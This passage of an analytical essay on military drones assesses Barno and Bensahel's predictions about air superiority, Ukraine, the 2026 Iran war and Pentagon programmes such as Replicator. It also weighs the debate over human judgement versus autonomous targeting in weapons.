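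### Was the record unbroken?

Lucas (2024), an Air Force officer, replied most directly in *The Drone Dilemma and the U.S. Air Force*. He argued that a one-way attack drone has more in common with a Scud missile than with an aircraft that bombs troops. He pointed out that if such a drone can end the record, an Iraqi Scud had already ended it 33 years earlier, on 25 February 1991, when it killed 27 American service members in Saudi Arabia by his count.

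Lucas also thought Barno and Bensahel had blamed the wrong service, or at least only one of the two responsible. Since a 1956 Pentagon memorandum, the Army has been mainly responsible for defending particular places against air attack, while the Air Force defends larger areas. Protecting a single outpost like Tower 22 would therefore fall mostly to the Army.

General James Slife, then the Air Force's vice chief of staff, gave the best answer to Lucas. Later in 2024, he conceded that Tower 22 had ended the service's 70-year claim that no American had come under air attack. In *Airpower at Any Scale*, he also treated drones as the Air Force's responsibility, writing that "If it operates in the air domain, it is airpower." The official definition of air superiority covers missiles as well as aircraft, so calling a drone a missile doesn't excuse the Air Force. The same definition also means that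 Lucas is right about 1991, and that Barno and Bensahel should not have called the record unbroken. Lucas accepted that the old division of work between the services may no longer suit a sky full of drones.

### Evolution or revolution?

Stacie Pettyjohn, who directs the defence programme at CNAS, published a different view two days before the March 2024 column. In *Drones are Transforming the Battlefield in Ukraine But in an Evolutionary Fashion*, Pettyjohn (2024) agreed that drones made it hard to gather troops, surprise the enemy or attack, but argued that they had not replaced air forces or won air superiority for anyone. The Turkish TB2, a large armed drone, almost disappeared from the front once Russian air defences began to work properly.

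She also thought small drones could not replace artillery. A standard American 155 mm shell contains almost 24 pounds of explosive, while an FPV drone carried about three. Guns can fire many shells in quick succession, but each FPV drone needed its own skilled pilot and a radio link that the enemy could jam. The drones worked best as spotters for the guns.

If drones now cause even 70 percent of casualties on parts of the front, they have become much more than spotters since Pettyjohn wrote. She had allowed for rapid change and suggested software that would keep a drone on its target after jamming cut the link. Her point about air superiority has held up better, since neither side has it after nearly five years of war and millions of drones. Whether this amounts to a revolution depends on the definition, which Pettyjohn herself called an academic debate.

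In *High Tech Hype and the Reality of Unmanned Systems*, Layton Mandle (2026), a researcher at the US Army War College, applies a stricter test. Mandle argues that a revolutionary weapon should change the outcome of wars, and that drones have brought only local successes. Russia copied Ukraine's drones, defences improved, and both armies still ran short of soldiers. The essay is dated August 2026, but its latest evidence is from December 2024, so Mandle's figure of 10 to 15 percent for vehicles destroyed by FPV drones is probably out of date. The wider argument deserves more weight, since drones have not yet won the war for either side.

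Bronk worries that the Pentagon will draw too many lessons from Ukraine. He accepts that small drones have changed infantry combat and that the US Army is behind, especially in stopping them. But in Ukraine two armies fight along a thinly held front of more than 600 miles, with neither controlling the air, whereas a war with China would be fought largely by ships, aircraft and long-range missiles. China has the world's largest drone industry but still gives priority to crewed aircraft and large warships. Bronk argues that the United States could lose its small remaining lead in such aircraft and warships if it spends too much on drones.

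Grieco and Bremer disagree about the Pacific. They argue that a Chinese fleet invading Taiwan would have to cross open water under constant observation, where large numbers of cheap drones could find its ships, wear down their defences and damage their radars. The approach is plausible for a defender close to the strait, but less helpful to American forces that must first cross an ocean, and nobody has tried it against a navy as strong as China's.

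### The war with Iran

The war that the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026 was a better test of Bronk's argument, because this time one side controlled the upper air. Foreign Affairs' *Losing the War of the Future* (2026) reports that American forces made more than 13,000 strikes in the 39 days before the ceasefire. In the same period, Iran launched over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region, and its attacks destroyed or damaged at least eight US aircraft.

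On the second day an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. Army investigators identified it as a jet-powered Shahed, according to ABC News' *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defenses* (2026). Radar did not detect it and no alarm sounded. Associated Press' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026) reports that the soldiers had taken off their helmets after an all-clear about 20 minutes earlier and were working in a building with wooden sides. Commanders had moved them there from a larger base to spread out their forces, a standard defence against missiles, but the new site had less protection from drones.

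The Army concluded that it had made "every effort" to prevent the deaths. Survivors disagree, and one told CBS News that the post's defences against drones amounted to "none" (*Army survivors of deadly attack in Kuwait dispute Pentagon's account*). The attack clearly resembles the one on Tower 22 two years earlier.

Iran also attacked American aircraft on the ground. On 27 March drones and missiles destroyed an E-3, a flying radar and command post, and damaged several refuelling tankers at a base in Saudi Arabia. Bremer and Grieco (2026) point out in *Iran's Asymmetric Counterair Campaign* that the Air Force had only 16 E-3s.

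In July the same two writers argued in Breaking Defense's *Iran was the most successful failure in US airpower history* (2026) that the United States won the air war above 20,000 feet, over Iran's cities and air defences, but lost a second one just above the Strait of Hormuz, where cheap drones and missiles made the passage too dangerous for tankers. The strait is 21 miles wide, and a drone from the Iranian coast can reach a ship in minutes. American forces had to stay close by to stop drones, but the threat to their bases had pushed many of their aircraft and ships farther back.

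*The Air Littoral Is a Maritime Problem Too* (Laird, 2026) reports that David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, has complained about critics who call airpower a failure whenever bombing does not topple a government. His argument is a fair defence of the campaign over Tehran. It works less well for Hormuz, where Bremer and Grieco complain that the Pentagon had no serious plan for the fight at low altitude.

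The 2026 war counts against Barno and Bensahel's claim that air superiority may be impossible, since the United States had it over much of Iran. Israel had won it there in less than four days in June 2025, according to CSIS's *Air Superiority in the Twenty-First Century*. But the 2026 war supports their narrower claim that air superiority no longer protects the people underneath. Iran's drones did not interfere prohibitively with American bombing, to use the term in the official definition, but its drones and missiles together did interfere prohibitively with shipping in the strait. It is unclear how much of this the drones achieved without the missiles.

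### What the Air Force has changed

The Air Force changed its language first. In February 2024, a few weeks before the column appeared, its chief of staff, General David Allvin, called for a "reinvention" of the service. Slife later asked whether drones were the Air Force's "battleship moment" and suggested that every airman might learn to fly small drones.

Slife named two cheaper programmes: the Enterprise Test Vehicle, which draws on commercial production methods, and the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, an uncrewed aircraft meant to fly with fighters. The Collaborative Combat Aircraft is mainly for fighting at high altitude, so it does little to help soldiers at a place like Tower 22. Grieco and Bremer complained in 2024 that when the Air Force thought about the air littoral at all, it focused on shooting down small drones and neglected using its own there.

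Much of the new money for small drones has gone through the wider Pentagon. Its Drone Dominance programme will spend $1 billion over two years on more than 200,000 FPV drones, according to Small Wars Journal. On Hammes's figures, $1 billion is slightly more than the lifetime cost of two F-35As. The Marine Corps had no FPV attack drones in October 2025 and about 3,500 by May 2026. The Pentagon has also copied Iran's Shahed drone. Its version, the LUCAS, costs $35,000, but Bremer and Grieco put the contract at only $30 million, enough for hundreds of drones, while Iran makes tens of thousands. They also wanted larger numbers of cheaper uncrewed aircraft to do the work of the tankers and radar aircraft that Iran attacked, but in April 2026 they saw "little sign" that the Pentagon would change its buying quickly enough.

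## How fast must armed forces adapt, and how much should machines decide?

In each of their columns on Ukraine, Barno and Bensahel complain that the US military changes too slowly. In March 2024 they admitted that the war had sped up the use of drones "in ways few of us could have predicted", but they thought the Air Force had been slow to react. Defences had fallen behind drones everywhere, a weakness they had once called the military's "protection deficit disorder". Their December 2024 column, which isn't about drones or AI, has the most figures on the harm that slowness could do in a long war.

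### Shells and recruits

Before the 2022 invasion, American factories made 14,000 standard 155 mm artillery shells a month. Ukraine was soon firing as many as 8,000 a day, which would have used up a month of American output in less than two days. The US Army spent several billion dollars on expanding production, and by December 2024, almost three years after the invasion, it expected to reach 70,000 to 80,000 a month soon. At that rate of fire, those shells would last Ukraine nine or ten days. Barno and Bensahel expected the same trouble with missiles, tanks and aircraft, and worse trouble with warships, which the United States can build in only four yards. They suggested making munitions jointly with Australia and repairing ships in South Korea.

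Soldiers are also slow to replace. Army doctrine assumes 24,000 casualties a month in a major war. Barno and Bensahel cite a study by Katherine Kuzminski and Taren Sylvester, who found that a draft would take more than six months to produce 100,000 recruits at best, and more than three and a half years at worst. Even in the best case, more than six months of drafting would replace only about four months of casualties, though some of the wounded would return to duty. The recruits would need at least 12 weeks of training before going overseas, and the Army had kept only two of the eight bases it used to prepare troops for Iraq and Afghanistan.

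Ukraine expanded its drone industry much faster. It had seven drone makers in 2022 and at least 500 in 2026, according to the Irregular Warfare Center's *Six Key Lessons from Ukraine Drone War*. The comparison is somewhat unfair because shell production requires forges and explosives plants, while a small workshop can assemble a drone from commercial parts. But it suggests that an army can get weapons sooner by choosing ones that are easier to make. Barno and Bensahel called for cheaper weapons in 2018 but didn't repeat that argument in the 2024 column.

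### Jamming, cables and software

The pilot of an FPV drone depends on two radio signals, one carrying commands to the drone and one carrying the picture back. A jammer drowns out one or both with noise on the same frequencies. Crews can switch to other frequencies, but the enemy can then adjust its jammers.

Small changes like these happen quickly. Andriy Zagorodnyuk, Ukraine's defence minister from 2019 to 2020, writes that modifying a weapon in response to a problem at the front often takes weeks or months, and sometimes days (Zagorodnyuk (2026), in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs*). An American veteran serving in Ukraine's army, who uses the call sign "Jackie", told the Lawfare podcast that a soldier who left his position seven days ago is about seven days behind.

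In 2024 Russian crews began flying drones on fibre-optic cable to get around jamming. The drone unrolls a thin glass fibre that carries the pilot's commands and the video, so the enemy has no radio link to jam or trace back to the pilot. But the spool adds weight, its length limits the range, and the fibre can snag or break. In May 2025 David Kirichenko wrote for the Atlantic Council that these drones were giving Russia an edge and might play a decisive part in its summer offensive. Ukraine adopted them too, though in April 2026 Zagorodnyuk still described Russia as especially active with them.

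Another way to deal with jamming is software that steers the drone over the last stretch of flight. It follows the pilot's chosen target in the camera's picture and keeps steering towards it if the link fails. Links often fail close to the target, where the jammers are and where hills or buildings block a low-flying drone's signal. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, automatic target recognition and help with navigation were routine in Ukraine by mid-2026.

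The claim that armies in Ukraine adapt within days is true of changes to frequencies and software settings, but new kinds of drone have taken a year or more to spread. Production can then rise quickly, as it did with Russia's jet-powered attack drones in the summer of 2026, but Russian engineers must have started work on those well before then.

Many Ukrainian brigades have their own workshops and stocks of parts, and the crews who fly the drones also modify them. Good ideas spread through messaging groups and personal contacts. In Russia the state plays a much larger part in choosing drone designs and mass-producing them. Mick Ryan, a retired Australian general, writes in SCSP's *Adaptation War* that where the Russians don't innovate, they are "fast followers". He adds that Russia now shares its lessons with Iran, North Korea and China.

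In Barno and Bensahel's examples from Iraq, soldiers at the front changed quickly and their superiors slowly. Russia's record shows that a central authority can also move fast if it copies what works and orders a great deal of it. American units would struggle to copy the Ukrainian method, because contractors often control the software and maintenance data for the units' equipment, and a brigade can't change a drone in a week if it has no right to repair it.

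Jamming pushes designers towards autonomy because a drone that doesn't need a radio link to its pilot can keep working when the signal is blocked. Hills, long distances and the curve of the Earth can also cut the link. Armies also want autonomy because it could save labour. CSIS counts three to six people for a single FPV strike, including the pilot, someone watching the sensors, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who approves the attack. An enemy who can't stop an autonomous drone by jamming its link can still try to fool its camera with smoke and decoys.

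### What Barno and Bensahel have said about AI

Barno and Bensahel have published only a few sentences on how much machines should decide. In 2018 they wrote that AI might speed up military operations so much that responding effectively would mean taking people out of the decision cycle. They called letting machines decide to kill people "fraught with moral peril", but added that it "may become necessary to survive on the future battlefield". They didn't say what the United States should allow, and they haven't returned to the question in their columns on Ukraine.

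Barno and Bensahel expected the speed of combat to force people out of the decision to attack. In Ukraine, the pressure to automate has come mainly from broken links between drones and their operators, and from a shortage of crews. This leaves more room for human control, because a person can choose the target before the link fails, whereas involving a person at any point would slow down a decision that had to be made at machine speed.

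In June 2022 Barno and Bensahel predicted that AI would make armies easier to find by picking out subtle patterns in their movements. Ukraine's Delta software is the closest match so far. Volunteers started it in 2016 as a digital map for soldiers in the Donbas. It now combines drone video, satellite data, acoustic sensors and reports that civilians send through a chatbot, and uses AI to analyse the video. Zagorodnyuk says the time between spotting a target and hitting it has fallen to minutes, sometimes seconds. This broadly supports the prediction, but most of the gain seems to come from sharing information quickly rather than from software noticing patterns that an analyst would miss.

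### How much do drones in Ukraine decide?

Sources disagree about how autonomous the weapons used in Ukraine are, sometimes within the same document. CSIS writes that nobody has fielded a drone that performs every function autonomously, and that Russia's V2U has come closest. A few pages later it urges the United States to hurry because Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". Jackie says the Ukrainians have weapons that guide themselves and choose their own targets. Zagorodnyuk finds fully autonomous weapons immature and often disappointing, and thinks most of the intelligence behind drone warfare is still human.

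Part of the disagreement is probably about words. When a drone picks out a vehicle by itself in an area a person chose, one observer might call it "self-targeting" and another might call it an assisted weapon. The safest reading is that a few drones search for their own targets, but in a typical strike a pilot finds the target and a commander approves the attack.

The more limited software seems to help a great deal. Kateryna Bondar, who co-wrote *Defining Autonomy*, estimated in an earlier CSIS study in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone strikes from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. These figures are too rough to treat as the result of a controlled trial, and crews may use the two kinds of drone against different targets. Even if the true gain is half as large, a unit would need far fewer drones and pilots for each hit.

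### The case for human judgement

Ray Ramos, who led a platoon of Army Rangers in Afghanistan, uses his own worst mistake to argue for human judgement. In August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers and then a machine-gun team reported enemy movement, so he let them fire. They hit the wrong place and wounded two Rangers (Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*).

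Ramos thinks AI might have helped him by comparing the reports and pointing out contradictions, but he doesn't want it to make the decision. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open sea, where there is little to misidentify. In a city, a child crouching by the road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. A soldier uses the situation to guess the child's intentions, but Ramos thinks software only compares the image with statistical patterns. Others, including the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, expect more data and computing power to close that gap.

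Ramos's story is honest, but it is awkward evidence for his conclusion. He had good information, trained men and air support, and human judgement still failed. Knowing whether a machine would do worse would require comparing how often people and machines make such mistakes in similar fighting. His point about responsibility is harder to answer. He immediately told his commander that the decision had been his. An army can question an officer, retrain him or put him on trial, which it can't do with software.

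The opposing case is that an army that waits will lose to one that doesn't. CSIS argues that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia learns from every drone it sends into battle. An army whose drones need a constant link to an operator will lose more of them to jamming and need more people for each strike. This is a strong argument for software that finishes an attack on a target a person has chosen, but a much weaker one for letting drones choose whom to attack, because there is little evidence so far that such drones do better in battle. CSIS only asks the US military to start experimenting in its training and exercises, which Ramos could probably accept.

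Letting a drone guide itself over the last stretch has a moral drawback, because once it loses its link to the operator, nobody can call off the attack if a civilian walks into view or a soldier tries to surrender. But armies have long accepted the same limitation in artillery shells, which can't be called back after firing.

### Are private companies combatants?

In December 2023 Barno and Bensahel raised another problem of control, over the commercial technology that armies depend on. Ukraine's forces relied on Starlink, the satellite internet network of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Barno and Bensahel wrote that Musk had repeatedly threatened to cut Ukraine off and that the US government could do little to stop him. It could shame him in public or nationalise Starlink, but they thought nationalisation was hard to imagine outside a war for national survival. They concluded that some private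 companies had "essentially become combatants".

They also asked whether Russia could lawfully attack the satellites, and whether the United States would then have to protect them or compensate the company. Such an attack might scare other companies away from helping armies. They said they weren't lawyers and didn't answer these questions. The word "combatant" describes the companies' power better than their legal status. In the law of war, a combatant is a person with the right to take part in the fighting, so a company can't be one. Its satellites may still become a lawful target if an army uses them.

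Russia had been using Starlink on long-range drones, which let pilots watch live video and steer them at distances that used to require a strategic weapon. Zagorodnyuk reports that Ukraine succeeded in restricting this use in February 2026. Ukraine could hardly have done so without help from SpaceX, which runs the network. Restricting access to a commercial service thus helped counter drones that air defences and jammers had struggled to stop.

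This supports Barno and Bensahel's main point about the power of such companies, but they feared that a company would abandon the army that relied on it. Here both armies were using the same network, and the restriction helped Ukraine. The case also shows that an army can lose the use of a weapon because of a company's decision, which is a good reason not to build one that depends on a single commercial network. For a similar reason, CSIS wants the US military to own the software that will direct large numbers of drones, so that no chief executive can decide how it is used.

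### Replicator and what followed

The Pentagon's main attempt to move faster was Replicator. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defence, announced it in August 2023. It aimed to field several thousand cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, mainly to deter China. In their March 2024 column, Barno and Bensahel wrote that it was "far from clear" that the programme would succeed.

They were right to doubt the deadline, at least. The exact number is secret, but by August 2025 the programme had delivered hundreds of drones, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* (2025). T. S. Allen, who had run its first phase, said that thousands more were on contract. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had told Congress in June that the programme had made "enormous strides" towards fielding thousands, but Responsible Statecraft reports that the Congressional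 Research Service found only hundreds by the target date.

Hicks and her former speechwriter Aaron Sherman defend the programme in *Move Fast and Scale*. They say they wanted to change how the Pentagon buys weapons as well as acquire drones, and that Replicator's approach and funding outlived the administration that started it. Hicks is judging her own programme, but their account of the obstacles is useful. The military kept its data in separate systems that AI software couldn't easily use. Congress had passed budgets so late that since 2011 the Pentagon had spent nearly five years in total on stopgap funding, which largely freezes money in existing programmes. The Chinese company DJI dominated the market for small drones and many of their parts.

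Barno and Bensahel use the MRAP, an armoured vehicle, as an example of slow buying. Hicks and Sherman explain that it finally reached the troops because it had firm support at the top, an almost unlimited budget and a design that manufacturers already had. Few programmes have all of these advantages, so a determined defence secretary is not enough.

The Pentagon has since reorganised its drone programmes several times. In late 2025 it moved Replicator to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group under Special Operations Command (The Washington Times, 2025). The group started with $225 million, and the Pentagon then asked Congress for about $54 billion for 2027, 240 times as much. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Hegseth put drones and defences against them under a single manager who reports directly to the Pentagon's leadership. These changes added to the existing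 Drone Dominance programme for FPV drones.

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. He said the lesson of Ukraine was that a force needs a system built to adapt, not that one type of drone wins wars (Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Barno and Bensahel wrote something similar in 2020, though nothing suggests he took it from them. He also named Musk as a co-director of a project on the future of warfare, which will give Musk, who owns Starlink, influence over the military's plans as well as its communications.

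The command is due to start work by 1 October 2027, more than four years after Hicks announced Replicator. According to a memo of 30 November, the Pentagon will send the president its choice of commander by 7 January (Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Congress must pass a law to create a full new command, but the memo states that Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if it doesn't.

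Software may be a harder problem than buying drones. CSIS found that each American service is building its own system for connecting sensors and weapons, and that each drone maker supplies control software for its own products. The Pentagon's best-established system, Maven, was designed for intelligence and targeting, not for directing thousands of drones. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told senators that Ukraine's Delta system connects every drone, sensor and weapon in one network. The Ukrainians built Delta around drones and other modern sensors and only later began connecting older systems to it. CSIS found that most of the American effort, by contrast, goes into connecting old systems with one another.

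The Pentagon's rules on autonomy are also changing. Its directive, in force since 2012, covers weapons that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. CSIS wants the definition to cover software that chooses targets for other weapons, not just the drone or missile that hits them. Noah Tan thinks the existing definitions need only an update, but agrees that people use "autonomous weapons" in incompatible ways (*The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, 2026). A commander who doesn't know whether a drone counts as autonomous can't be sure which rules apply to it.

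In March 2024 Barno and Bensahel called defending against drones one of the military's most pressing tasks, but paperwork still delays these defences. In November 2026 Hegseth had to issue a corrected version of his guidance on speeding up approval for weapons that shoot drones down (Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).
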